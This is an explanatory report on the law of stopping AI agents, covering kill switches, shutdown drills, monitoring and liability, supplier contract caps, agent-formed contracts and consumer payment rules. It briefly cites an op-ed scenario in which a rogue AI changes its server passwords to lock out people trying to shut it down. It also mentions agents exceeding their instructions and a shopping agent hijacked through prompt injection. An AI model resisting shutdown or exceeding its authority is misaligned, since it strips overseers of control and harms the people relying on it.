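No single switch can stop a model that runs in many places. A developer may run copies on thousands of machines in several countries, and cloud companies may sell access to the same model through their own services. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. TechRound says that a legal switch provides no control without the technical means to enforce it.

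The strength of the objection depends on the legal duty. A deployer can usually stop its own agent by cutting off its tools and accounts, even if the model keeps running. A developer can refuse requests to the copies it hosts if it knows where they all are. The main gap is that neither measure reaches copies that outsiders run. SB 1047 excluded those copies, and Lieu's case for the federal bill also focuses on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps.

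A more ambitious proposal would put the switch in the hardware. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2024 that AI chips run only with a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a downloaded model by letting them lapse. Chips already sold without the feature would be unaffected. The licensing system would also be a tempting target for hackers, and would give its operator power over every other program on those chips.

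Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that mandatory switches are themselves dangerous. In its opening scenario, a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A switch outside the AI's reach is the obvious defence, but anyone who stole the credentials for a central switch could turn off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies use.

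Even a justified shutdown harms people who did nothing wrong. Suppose 50,000 businesses depend on a model and each loses $1,000 a day without it. A three-day shutdown costs them $150 million, more than the House bill's damage threshold for an incident. If the alternative is a 10% chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion and shutting down is still worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $100 million and the shutdown costs more than it saves. If officials can identify the 200 accounts involved, suspending only those would cost $200,000 a day, which is worthwhile even at much lower odds.

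Defenders of the bill can point out that it requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as slower or partial measures, such as limiting the number of requests, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. McEachran advises businesses to plan for a shutdown. The printing company could go back to a clerk and a fixed reorder level for paper, but a company that has replaced most of its customer service staff with agents would find it harder to go back.

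### How a regulator could test each duty

Neither Article 14 nor the House bill prescribes timed drills, though technical standards or later rules could.

An inspector could test a deployer by triggering a harmless fault, such as a fake application in a hiring system, at an hour the company does not know in advance. The inspector would time how long the last affected agent took to stop and check whether staff could tell which tasks had finished. Stopping within two hours might be a pass if the agent's rejections go out the next day, but not if it sends them immediately.

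One successful drill is weak evidence that a company can reliably stop its agent. A stopping procedure that fails one time in ten will still pass ten drills in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten, a regulator would need to see 29 passes in a row, assuming the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. A company could test an automatic cut-off 29 times in a month, but it would not want to wake a manager that often, so tests of the human part of the procedure will leave more doubt.

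A developer could test its shutdown by turning off the model in one region or retiring an old version ahead of schedule, since testing on the whole live model would harm customers. Inspectors would keep sending requests by every known route, including cloud resellers and the developer's internal accounts, and record the last reply. This test might have found the model version that OpenAI overlooked during its shutdown in July.

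To test a state's power to stop an AI system, officials could send the company a practice order at night and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority to act. They could also send a forged order to see whether a competent impostor could trigger a shutdown. Checking orders takes time, however, and a company that spends six hours verifying a genuine one may be too slow in an emergency. The exercise should also test the officials by giving them incomplete evidence about a fictional incident and asking them to identify the model involved, choose the narrowest measure that would work and write down their reasons.

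## Whether monitoring without a means of stopping adds to liability

If the printing company fails a drill, it has a record showing that it could not stop its purchasing agent. Ordinary monitoring leaves similar records. If the agent does damage that nobody can stop, the company's logs may show that it knew about the problem for hours, whereas a company that kept no logs could say it didn't know.

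Reed and colleagues argue that regulation can discourage companies from monitoring their agents well. A company that monitors lightly can plausibly plead ignorance, but thorough monitoring removes that excuse, and what the company learns may oblige it to intervene. They expect a company to prefer ignorance if it would learn of a problem too late to prevent harm but early enough to be responsible for it. A deployer that receives alerts but cannot stop its agent is in that position.

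One discovery can also create legal problems under several laws at once. In one example, monitoring required by a financial regulator reveals that an AI system is biased. The finding could put the firm in breach of financial rules, data protection law and the EU AI Act, and the firm can no longer deny knowing about the bias.

Reed and colleagues give no figures for how many companies avoid knowledge in this way, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations for fear of creating proof of negligence. These companies may be wrong about the law, because ignorance helps against only some claims.

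### What a company ought to know

In negligence, a court considers both what the company knew (actual knowledge) and what a reasonable company in its place would have known (constructive or imputed knowledge). A company that did not monitor its agent can therefore use its ignorance as a defense only if a reasonable company would not have monitored it either.

In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios. Mukherjee and Chang apply the case to AI, arguing that once safety logs are available, companies have a duty to act on them.

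A radio would have saved the barges because the tugs could have reached a harbour. If the printing company had no way to stop its agent, it could argue in its defence that logs, unlike a radio, would have changed nothing. But that defence amounts to admitting that it ran an agent it could neither monitor nor stop, and the claimant could argue that running it was careless.

Published incidents make it harder for a deployer to plead ignorance. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that because agents have already exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, a deployer ought to know about that kind of harm, even if nobody could predict the particular mistake. They extend this to agents that employees use without permission and that directors have never heard of. They are promoting their own system for registering agents and rely partly on Australian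 law, but English and US courts also generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable.

Deliberate ignorance is riskier than neglect. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) calls a company negligent if it fails to build systems that would reveal an AI system's flaws, and reckless if it uses the AI system despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. A company is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a process that would reveal the truth. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as knowledge. The company had to believe that a fact was probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager's email saying the company should turn off logging because a court might see the logs could be worse evidence than the logs.

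Actual knowledge still matters for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a claimant can win them by proving, among other things, that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's rights or safety. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must connect that disregard to an officer, director or senior manager. An alert that such a person read and ignored would be strong evidence of it, so Reed and colleagues' concern carries more weight here than in an ordinary claim for compensation.

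### Duties that begin with a warning

The concern also applies where a statute requires a company to act on what it learns. Suppose a company in the EU uses an agent to screen job applicants. From December 2027, if an alert gives the company reason to suspect a risk, the EU AI Act could require it to suspend the agent, and it would break the law if it had no way to do so.

But turning off the alerts would breach the Act's duty to monitor. The maximum fine is the same for failing to monitor as for failing to suspend, generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional and whether the company reported it. A rejected applicant's complaint could also give the company reason to suspect a risk, even if it had no logs.

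Ignorance helps a company even less where the law requires a particular result. Reed and colleagues explain that under data protection law the reason for a failure does not matter in theory, but that regulators are often lenient towards companies that followed their guidance and had good controls.

### What directors have to watch

Under US company law, directors can be liable both for failing to monitor their company and for ignoring problems they find. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors for these failures under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. They sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to people its AI agent has harmed.

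The shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith. They can do so by showing that the directors never set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and consciously ignored it.

Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder suit over a board's alleged failure to monitor. The suit followed a listeria outbreak linked to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, in which three people died. The court let the claim proceed, reasoning that a board which makes no effort to inform itself about a critical compliance issue has arguably not acted in good faith.

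Boeing's board, by contrast, received a lot of information. Shareholders sued after a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024. Shareholders often build such claims from internal records that Delaware law lets them inspect, as Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. In this case they filled 95 pages with reports the board had received over three years, and argued that almost every one was a warning.

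The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim on 13 August 2026. It objected that their theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A report counts as a warning only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The ruling is the most direct judicial answer so far to the fear that good monitoring creates liability, though it protects directors and not the company.

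The ruling also suggests that a board should start working on a fix if it learns that nobody can stop the company's agents. Boeing's directors had heard repeatedly that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps, and according to a 2023 report, the remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. The court found no bad faith because management was working on the problem. A board that pays for a means of stopping its agents is therefore probably safe even if the work goes slowly, but one that hears about the problem every quarter and does nothing takes a larger risk. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a decision that oversight claims can succeed when leaders do not respond in good faith to clear warnings. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that officers also owe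 a duty of oversight, so a head of technology who ignores alerts could face a claim too.

Much of what agents do wrong falls outside *Caremark*, because the court distinguishes ordinary business risk from the risk of breaking the law. Shareholders would have a much better case if an agent stored solvent illegally or discriminated against job applicants than if it wasted money on paper, which is a business risk.

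Many companies use AI to decide which problems to report, which also affects what reaches the board. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that directors can't have consciously ignored a warning they never received. But they may have to act on signs that the monitoring itself is failing, such as an unexplained fall in alerts or complaints from outsiders about problems the system missed. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI as of 14 May 2026.

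### Logs as evidence

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, including an agent's logs. Mukherjee and Chang compare these logs to the internal safety reports that courts already accept as proof of what a manufacturer knew.

Deleting logs after an accident is legally risky. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records. If it loses irreplaceable records because it failed to take those steps, the court can order measures to offset the harm to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

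However, the rule covers only records that existed, so it does not penalise a company that never logged anything. This is perhaps the best legal argument for not monitoring agents.

The argument is weaker in England. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ferry worker claimed that noise on board had caused hearing loss, but the company had failed in its duty to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal held that a company whose own breach leaves the claimant without enough evidence risks having the court decide the facts against it. A deployer that breaches a duty to monitor its agent might be treated the same way.

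*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a stricter approach for agents, in which courts would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design. Courts could also presume that the missing records would have been unfavourable, or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. If courts adopted this approach, a company would gain much less by keeping no records.

### The same fault at three companies

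Many deployers may be unable to stop their agents. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent in agentic systems, the technical means was mostly what was missing, rather than the legal authority. These are reported incidents, so they don't show how often deployers in general lack a stop.

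When an agent overspends, usually only its deployer loses money, so nobody else has a claim against the deployer. Suppose instead that a publisher gives the printing company an account from which to buy paper for the publisher's books, under a contract that requires reasonable care. At 03:00 a fault makes the purchasing agent start buying a $600 pallet of paper every minute, in a size nobody else wants. By the time staff arrive at 09:00 and have it stopped, the agent has bought 360 pallets for $216,000.

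If an alert had gone off at 03:05 and someone on call had been able to stop the agent, the company could have halted it by 03:20, after spending $12,000. That would have prevented the loss of the other $204,000. The publisher's case depends on what the company had in place.

| | No logs and no stop | Logs and alerts, but no stop | Alerts and a stop that nobody used |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company knew | Nothing until 09:00 | That the agent was overspending, once someone read the alert | The same |
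| How the publisher can prove the loss | From bank and sellers' records | Minute by minute, from the logs | Minute by minute, from the logs |
| The main fault | Running the agent blind, with no way to stop it | Running the agent with no way to stop it | Leaving the stop unused |
| The company's best defence | Nobody could have expected this | After the alert, nothing could be done | Nobody could reasonably have answered at 03:05 |
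| Avoidable loss | $204,000 | $204,000 | $204,000 |

The company that had a stop but didn't use it is worst off. The publisher can prove that the company had a warning and a way to act on it, and can calculate what each minute of delay cost. If a senior manager read the alert and ignored it, the publisher might also have a case for extra damages in states that allow them for this kind of claim. If the alert reached nobody because the company had no one on call at night, the fault looks more like ordinary carelessness, but it is still easy to prove.

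The company with alerts but no means of stopping its agent is somewhat easier to sue than the one without logs, because the publisher can use the logs to show how the agent failed and when the company learned of it. But the main fault is the same at both companies, since each let an agent spend a customer's money without being able to stop it. The compensation would also be the same, because it depends on the publisher's loss, not on how much the company knew.

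Even after the alert, a manager could still have emailed the sellers at 03:10 to explain that the agent was malfunctioning and ask them not to cut any paper before morning. Where UNCITRAL's model law applies, the email might also have kept later orders from binding the buyer, because the sellers would have known of the malfunction. If the manager sent no such email, the publisher could point to that as a second failure.

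Knowledge of the fault matters most when the company decides whether to run the agent again the following night. A company that couldn't stop its agent at 03:05 can still leave it off. If it runs the agent unchanged and the fault returns, it can no longer argue that the fault was unforeseeable. The same is true of the company without logs, because by then it would have seen the bank statement.

### What monitoring is worth to the company

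Suppose the publisher has a 60% chance of winning $204,000 from the company if there are no logs, and an 80% chance if there are. The company's expected liability is $122,400 without logs and $163,200 with them, so keeping logs adds $40,800.

The company recovers that cost if the alerts help it reduce the loss by a quarter, to $153,000, since 80% of that is also $122,400. An email to the sellers might achieve this if they haven't yet cut much of the paper. With a working stop, the loss falls to $12,000, far less than either figure even if the company had to pay all of it. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive not to monitor when they can't act on what they see. Adding a stop reduces that incentive and saves more than switching off the logs would.

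Monitoring also helps the company defend itself. Boeing's directors won largely because the records showed that the board was paying attention. The company can use logs to show that a loss was smaller than the claimant says, or that somebody else caused it. Without logs, it might have to pay the publisher and have no evidence for a claim against the supplier.

Monitoring may still cost the company more than it saves. If the company has no way to stop the agent, the sellers ignore its email and the supplier is insolvent, the logs may mainly help the publisher. Reed and colleagues are right about that case, but the company could avoid it by putting a cap on the account.

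### Rewarding companies that look

Lawmakers could reduce the incentive further with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all penalties if it meets set conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The safe harbour could exclude serious and bad-faith violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a similar policy for decades. Under the 2000 version, a company that meets all the conditions avoids the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules.

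The condition about correction is useful because a safe harbour that rewarded reporting alone would let a company keep running a dangerous agent as long as it kept reporting the danger. To qualify under this condition, a deployer that reports an agent it can't stop would have to find a way to control it or stop using it.

Some regulators and laws already give limited credit to companies that report or discover their own violations. Reed and colleagues note that the UK's data protection regulator has said it takes self-reporting into account. A Texas AI law in force since 1 January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, but the law covers only certain misuses of AI and only the attorney general can enforce it.

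None of these measures would protect the printing company from the publisher, because they reduce penalties owed to the state, not compensation owed to victims. If the company fears a lawsuit more than a fine, a lower fine will not persuade it to keep logs. A safe harbour that also blocked private claims would be a stronger incentive, but it would leave the publisher to bear the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate, and favours making it easy to report anonymously to a government database.

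Safe harbours can also discourage precautions that are not on the official list. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) considers doctors who are protected from malpractice claims if they follow a guideline. It suggests also protecting doctors who depart from the guideline for good medical reasons and document those reasons. A safe harbour for deployers could similarly accept a hard spending cap in place of round-the-clock staff.

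Another approach is to shift the burden of proof onto companies that provide no evidence. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that a developer that keeps its practices closed should have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm, while one that registers its practices would be assessed against a recognised standard. A similar rule for deployers would require a company without logs to disprove the publisher's account. That would be hard on a small company that lost its records through bad luck, so the rule would need an exception for honest failures.

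Economic theory supports making companies pay for harm regardless of what their own records show. In simplified form, the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) sets an AI vendor's level of precaution, up to a maximum, at

e = (E + O) / k

where E is the pressure from penalties that depend on evidence, O is the pressure from penalties tied to the harm itself and k reflects the cost of precautions. Suppose k is 1 and the vendor can cut E from 4 to 2 by making its system harder to audit. If O is zero, precautions fall by half. If O is 6, they fall only from 10 to 8. The paper calls this a stylised benchmark and acknowledges that real liability law does not detect or compensate every harm. But it suggests that safe harbours work best alongside liability that a company can't escape by keeping poor records.

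### Rulings that would settle the question

The clearest test would be a negligence case against a deployer that kept no logs. If a court found the deployer careless for failing to monitor its agent, and awarded as much in damages as it would against one that had monitored, companies would have little reason to avoid knowing what their agents do. If the court excused the deployer because the harm was unforeseeable, while another court held a company that monitored its agent well liable for a similar fault, Reed and colleagues' warning would be right for negligence as well as regulation.

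A court could also decide whether an alert creates a new duty when the deployer has no way to stop the agent. It might hold that the only fault was deploying the agent, in which case the alert adds evidence but no liability. Or it might hold that the deployer had to warn sellers and customers as soon as it knew, and that failing to do so was a separate wrong. In Delaware, shareholders could test whether a board acts in bad faith if it does nothing after repeatedly learning that nobody can stop an agent doing legally sensitive work.

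The first relevant ruling may come from California. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Unless the case settles, the court may have to decide whether OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July show that the company was careful or that it knew of the danger and carried on.

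## How contracts divide the loss

If the printing company has to pay for its agent's mistake, it will want to recover the money from the supplier. How much it can recover depends mainly on their contract, and standard terms usually leave the company with most of the loss.

### What the standard terms promise

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for what its agents do, including what they buy. The terms cover OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, and similar features. The customer must set clear instructions and limits, review the agent's actions and provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. If a purchase goes wrong, the customer must take it up with the bank or payment company.

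OpenAI makes its general promises to businesses in a separate agreement. The table compares the May 2025 version of that agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, indicates that OpenAI's 2026 terms keep the same cap.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty (a promise about performance) | The service will broadly match its documentation | None; the service comes "as is" |
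| Most that either side can recover | What the customer paid in the past 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees | What the customer paid in the past 12 months, except for indemnities |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Excluded, except under indemnities |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
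| Indemnity from the customer | Claims about its content, the applications it builds or its breaches of the agreement | Claims about its inputs and data, or about use that breaks certain rules |
| Checking the output | The customer's job | The customer's job, including deciding where a person should review it |
| When the developer may suspend access | A legal requirement, a breach by the customer or a security emergency | Similar reasons, and also if serving the customer would cost much more or a vendor cuts Anthropic off |

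OpenAI's warranty offers limited protection against an agent's mistakes. If the documentation warns that the model can make errors, an agent that orders forty pallets instead of four may not put OpenAI in breach of the warranty. *You're Only Liable Twice*, a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, raises the question of whether a supplier is in breach when its agent works perfectly but produces an unexpected result. English law gives no general answer, so the outcome depends largely on the wording of the contract.

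The developers' indemnities would help if the agent copied someone's photograph into a catalogue, but not if solvent it ordered caught fire and burned down the building next door. Even for copied work, both companies exclude some claims that arise from combining their service with other companies' technology. A purchasing agent nearly always combines them, because it works through a mailbox, a stock system and sellers' websites.

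Both developers may suspend access, but neither developer's terms require it to halt an agent within a fixed time when the customer asks. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. If a suspension left the printing company between two solvent contracts, the company would bear the cost.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a service that passes payment requests between agents, digital wallets and sellers. The customer must test and monitor its use of the service, add suitable safeguards such as human approval, and accept sole responsibility for the transactions. AWS may limit the size or number of payments at any time, but it has no duty to do so and is therefore not liable if it doesn't. AWS also warns that its AI services are not intended for operating hazardous environments, and makes customers responsible for any liability if they use them there. A supplier could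 cite that clause after a solvent fire, although buying solvent may not count as operating the warehouse where it is stored.

Buying through an intermediary adds another contract. A company that uses Anthropic's Claude Platform through AWS is still subject to Anthropic's terms. Google Cloud disclaims all liability for agents on its platform that come with separate terms, so the customer has to seek compensation from the agent's provider. If the customer bought Google's services from a reseller, Google's liability cap is based on the fees the customer paid the reseller. Google also won't pay damages that the customer has already claimed from the reseller for the same event.

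Sellers get even less protection. Under OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, OpenAI's total liability to a merchant is $1,000.

A developer can defend these terms by pointing out that a customer who pays $120,000 a year would pay the same fee whether it gave an agent access to a $500 account or a $50 million one. But the cap is just as low when the loss comes from a fault in the model that the customer could not have found.

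### Dividing a $2 million loss

Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent place $200,000 of unwanted orders an hour, starting at 22:00. A manager notices at 22:30 and asks the supplier to stop the agent, but the supplier's support line is closed. The agent runs until 08:00 and commits the company to $2 million. The contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, which are $120,000.

If the orders bind the company and no exception to the cap applies, the company bears $1.88 million. The table shows how other arrangements would change this amount, assuming that the supplier is liable for the original fault and the company can't resell any of the goods.

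| Arrangement | Total loss | Supplier pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap of a year's fees | $2 million | $120,000 | $1.88 million |
| The same, with a $250,000 spending cap on the agent | $250,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 |
| The supplier must halt the agent within 30 minutes of a request, and does | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| The supplier has that duty but breaks it, and the liability cap applies | $2 million | $120,000 | $1.88 million |
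| The supplier breaks the duty, and the liability cap does not cover late stops | $2 million | $1.92 million | $80,000 |
| Liability cap of ten times a year's fees | $2 million | $1.2 million | $800,000 |

The spending cap helps most for the least effort, because the deployer can set it without the supplier's agreement and it works even if the supplier goes bankrupt. A duty to halt the agent is worth much less if the ordinary liability cap applies to it. Once the supplier owes the $120,000 maximum for the original fault, it owes nothing more for ignoring the manager's call all night. The deployer therefore needs to negotiate the duty and the remedy together.

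The company may not recover even $120,000. The cap is the most the supplier might have to pay, and the company must first prove that the supplier broke the contract or was otherwise at fault. If the supplier sold the agent "as is", the company might recover nothing for the original fault. The supplier could also argue that the money owed to paper sellers is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes.

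Sometimes the company can recover more than the cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence. A supplier on similar terms might lose its cap if it had known about the fault for weeks and told nobody. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law allows. California law governs those terms for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for deliberate injury. Few agent failures are deliberate, so this exception would rarely help the company.

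A higher cap doesn't have to be expensive if failures are rare and unrelated. Raising it from $120,000 to $1.2 million exposes the supplier to another $1.08 million. If the chance of losing that extra amount is 1% a year, the added expected cost is $10,800 a year, or 9% of the fee.

But failures of AI agents are often related, because one bad update can reach many customers at once. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers who each pay $120,000 a year, and an update causes 50 of them to lose $2 million each. With the lower cap, the supplier owes $6 million, half its annual revenue. With the higher one, it owes $60 million. If the fault was in the model and the supplier paid the developer $3 million over the past year, a cap like Anthropic's would limit what it could recover from the developer to $3 million. A small supplier that accepted the higher cap would probably go bankrupt, leaving its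 customers with much less than it had promised them. They would have to claim the rest on their own insurance, if their policies cover such a loss.

### The neighbour never agreed to the cap

A contract generally binds only the companies that made it. A neighbour whose building burns down can still sue the supplier for the full loss, because the neighbour never agreed to cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. The cap matters again once the neighbour has been paid and the two companies argue over who should bear the cost.

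Suppose the fire causes $10 million of damage in England, and a court finds the printing company and the supplier equally to blame. The neighbour can usually recover the whole sum from either. If the company pays, it can claim a $5 million contribution from the supplier under the 1978 statute. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that contracts can prevent or limit such claims. If the liability cap applies to the company's claim, the supplier contributes $120,000 and the company bears the remaining $9.88 million.

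If the neighbour sues the supplier instead, the supplier pays $10 million and can ask the company for $5 million. The supplier then bears $5 million rather than $120,000, only because the neighbour chose a different defendant.

Suppliers can avoid this by requiring an indemnity from the customer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, customers must cover outsiders' claims related to applications they have built, and the cap does not limit that obligation. If a similar indemnity covered the fire, the supplier could pass the entire $10 million back to the printing company, as long as the company could pay. The company's own claims against the supplier would still be capped at $120,000. A deployer that can negotiate only a few changes should therefore ask for the indemnity to exclude harm the supplier caused.

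### When the agent's orders bind the company

The company owes the $2 million only if the agent's orders are binding contracts. In most places they can be, even if nobody at either company looked at them. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, allows two automated systems to form a contract without any person reviewing the terms. UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting does the same, but it applies only where a country enacts it.

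The Model Law's exception for sellers who should have realised that something was wrong depends on what is normal. A seller that has delivered four pallets a week for three years should probably question an order for 3,000, but a seller dealing with the company for the first time has no earlier orders to compare it with. If the $2 million were split among forty sellers, each order would look more ordinary, so the company might find it harder to escape them than a single order for the full amount.

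#### A right to correct mistakes, for people only

Section 10 of the US statute lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly report the mistake, must not have benefited from anything received, and must take reasonable steps to return it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

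The printing company can't use it to cancel the forty pallets, because the company's software made the mistake, not a person. It may help the other side. Suppose a self-employed paper merchant answers the agent's request for a quote and types $60 a pallet instead of $600. If the agent accepts without asking for confirmation, the merchant may be able to cancel. The company can protect its bargains by having the agent repeat the price and quantity and wait for a yes.

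The ordinary law of mistake governs mistakes outside section 10. It usually helps a buyer only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be extremely unfair.

It can be hard to establish what a seller knew when the seller also uses software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding and that the exchange had broken its contract with the trader who profited. The programs followed fixed rules and had no knowledge of their own, so the court examined what the trader's programmer had known and intended. A court may need a different test for an AI agent, which can detect an absurd price during the run and accept it anyway without any programmer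 having decided this in advance.

#### Telling sellers what the agent may buy

English law may reach the same result through apparent authority. A company that makes someone appear authorised to place orders for it may be bound by those orders, even if that person exceeds private instructions. Technology's Legal Edge predicts that English courts will consider applying this rule to AI agents and warns that a company may find it hard to disprove apparent authority.

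A $5,000 limit in the agent's prompt would therefore not protect the company from a seller that never saw it. The company would be better protected if it told its regular sellers in writing that no order from the agent above $5,000 is valid until a named manager confirms it. A seller that ignored this notice would have a weak claim to be paid for 3,000 pallets. Unlike a better contract with the supplier, the notice could prevent the $2 million debt from arising.

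### Consumers who give an agent access to their money

US law protects consumers against unauthorised payments, but a payment by their own agent may not count as unauthorised. Regulation E, the federal rule for electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, generally limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft. But under the official commentary, a consumer who gave someone the card is fully liable when that person exceeds their authority, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

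Suppose a consumer lets a shopping agent use their debit card for groceries, and on Monday it spends $900 on concert tickets. If the bank treats the agent like a friend who borrowed the card, the consumer bears the $900. The consumer switches off the agent in its app that evening, but the switch fails and the agent spends another $400 on Tuesday. The consumer may have to bear that loss too, because they used the app instead of notifying the bank. If they had called the bank on Monday, Tuesday's payment would have been unauthorised.

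The comparison with a friend is not exact, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank could treat the agent's developer as the person who received the card details, or treat the agent as a tool the consumer used to make the payment. Either way, the consumer would probably pay for an honest mistake by the agent.

Who pays is less clear if a fraudster hijacks the agent through prompt injection. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access through fraud. The consumer would argue that this happened, while the bank would reply that the fraudster never had the card details and only influenced an agent that did.

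Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so the printing company would have to rely on its contract with the bank and on state law.

The card networks are trying to make purchases by agents easier to identify. Visa and Mastercard launched programmes in 2025 that give an agent a token, a substitute for the card number that can carry its own hard spending limits. The bank can cancel the token without replacing the card, which lets consumers stop an agent's payments quickly. The token also helps settle disputes about which agent made a purchase, but a valid token does not prove that the cardholder wanted what the agent bought.

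### Clauses for stopping an agent

A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms than the standard ones. These are the most useful requests for control over an agent.

| Clause | What the deployer should ask for | Why a supplier may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Right to stop | A pause button, and a duty on the supplier to stop the agent on request | An impostor could make the request, or a stop could interrupt a payment |
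| Response time | A halt within a set number of minutes, at any hour | It needs staff on call all night |
| Access to logs | Complete traces, including after the contract ends | Traces may reveal prompts and designs to competitors |
| Notice of model changes | Warning before an update, and time to test it or keep the old version | The developer may give the supplier little warning |
| Tested shutdown | Regular drills, with the results | Drills interrupt service, and poor results could become evidence in a lawsuit |

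A supplier's promise to "respond" within 30 minutes might mean only that someone answers the phone. The clause should measure the time from the deployer's request until the last copy of the agent can no longer act. It can't make up for the deployer's delay in noticing the problem unless the supplier also agrees to monitor the agent.

The remedy must also be large enough to matter. Cloud companies often compensate customers for poor service with credits against future bills. If the printing company pays $10,000 a month and gets a 10% credit for a late stop, the supplier loses $1,000 while the agent spends $200,000 an hour.

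The notice clause in OpenAI's 2025 agreement is narrow. The company must tell customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to choose to end the contract. OpenAI would not have to tell them about an update that makes an agent faster and more willing to place large orders, because such an update does not reduce what the service can do.

Contracts can also set how much freedom an agent has. Autonoma, a small vendor, defines four levels in its licence. At the lowest level agents only observe, at the second they need approval before they act, at the third they act while the customer can intervene, and at the highest they act alone within limits the customer sets. Parties could attach a different liability cap to each level. A supplier might accept more liability where a person has to approve each order than where the agent works unattended,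 although approval fatigue may make the difference in risk smaller than it looks.

Suppliers have good reasons for some of their objections. A supplier that runs a developer's model can't promise to keep an old version that the developer is about to retire. Technology's Legal Edge notes that vendors also want to protect their "crown jewels". A deployer could accept an independent expert's review of confidential material, or ask for a log of the agent's actions that leaves out the supplier's prompts. Suppliers have a weaker case for refusing a pause button, which reveals no secrets and also reduces the supplier's exposure.

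### Outsourcing rules as bargaining power

A small printing company can't make a large supplier negotiate, but a regulator can give a whole industry the same demands. Chapter SYSC 8 of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, in force for many financial firms, does this for outsourced work. A firm stays fully responsible to the regulator for work it hands to a supplier. If the work is critical or important, the firm must also make sure that

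- it can supervise the supplier and act if the work goes wrong
- it can end the arrangement without harming its service to customers
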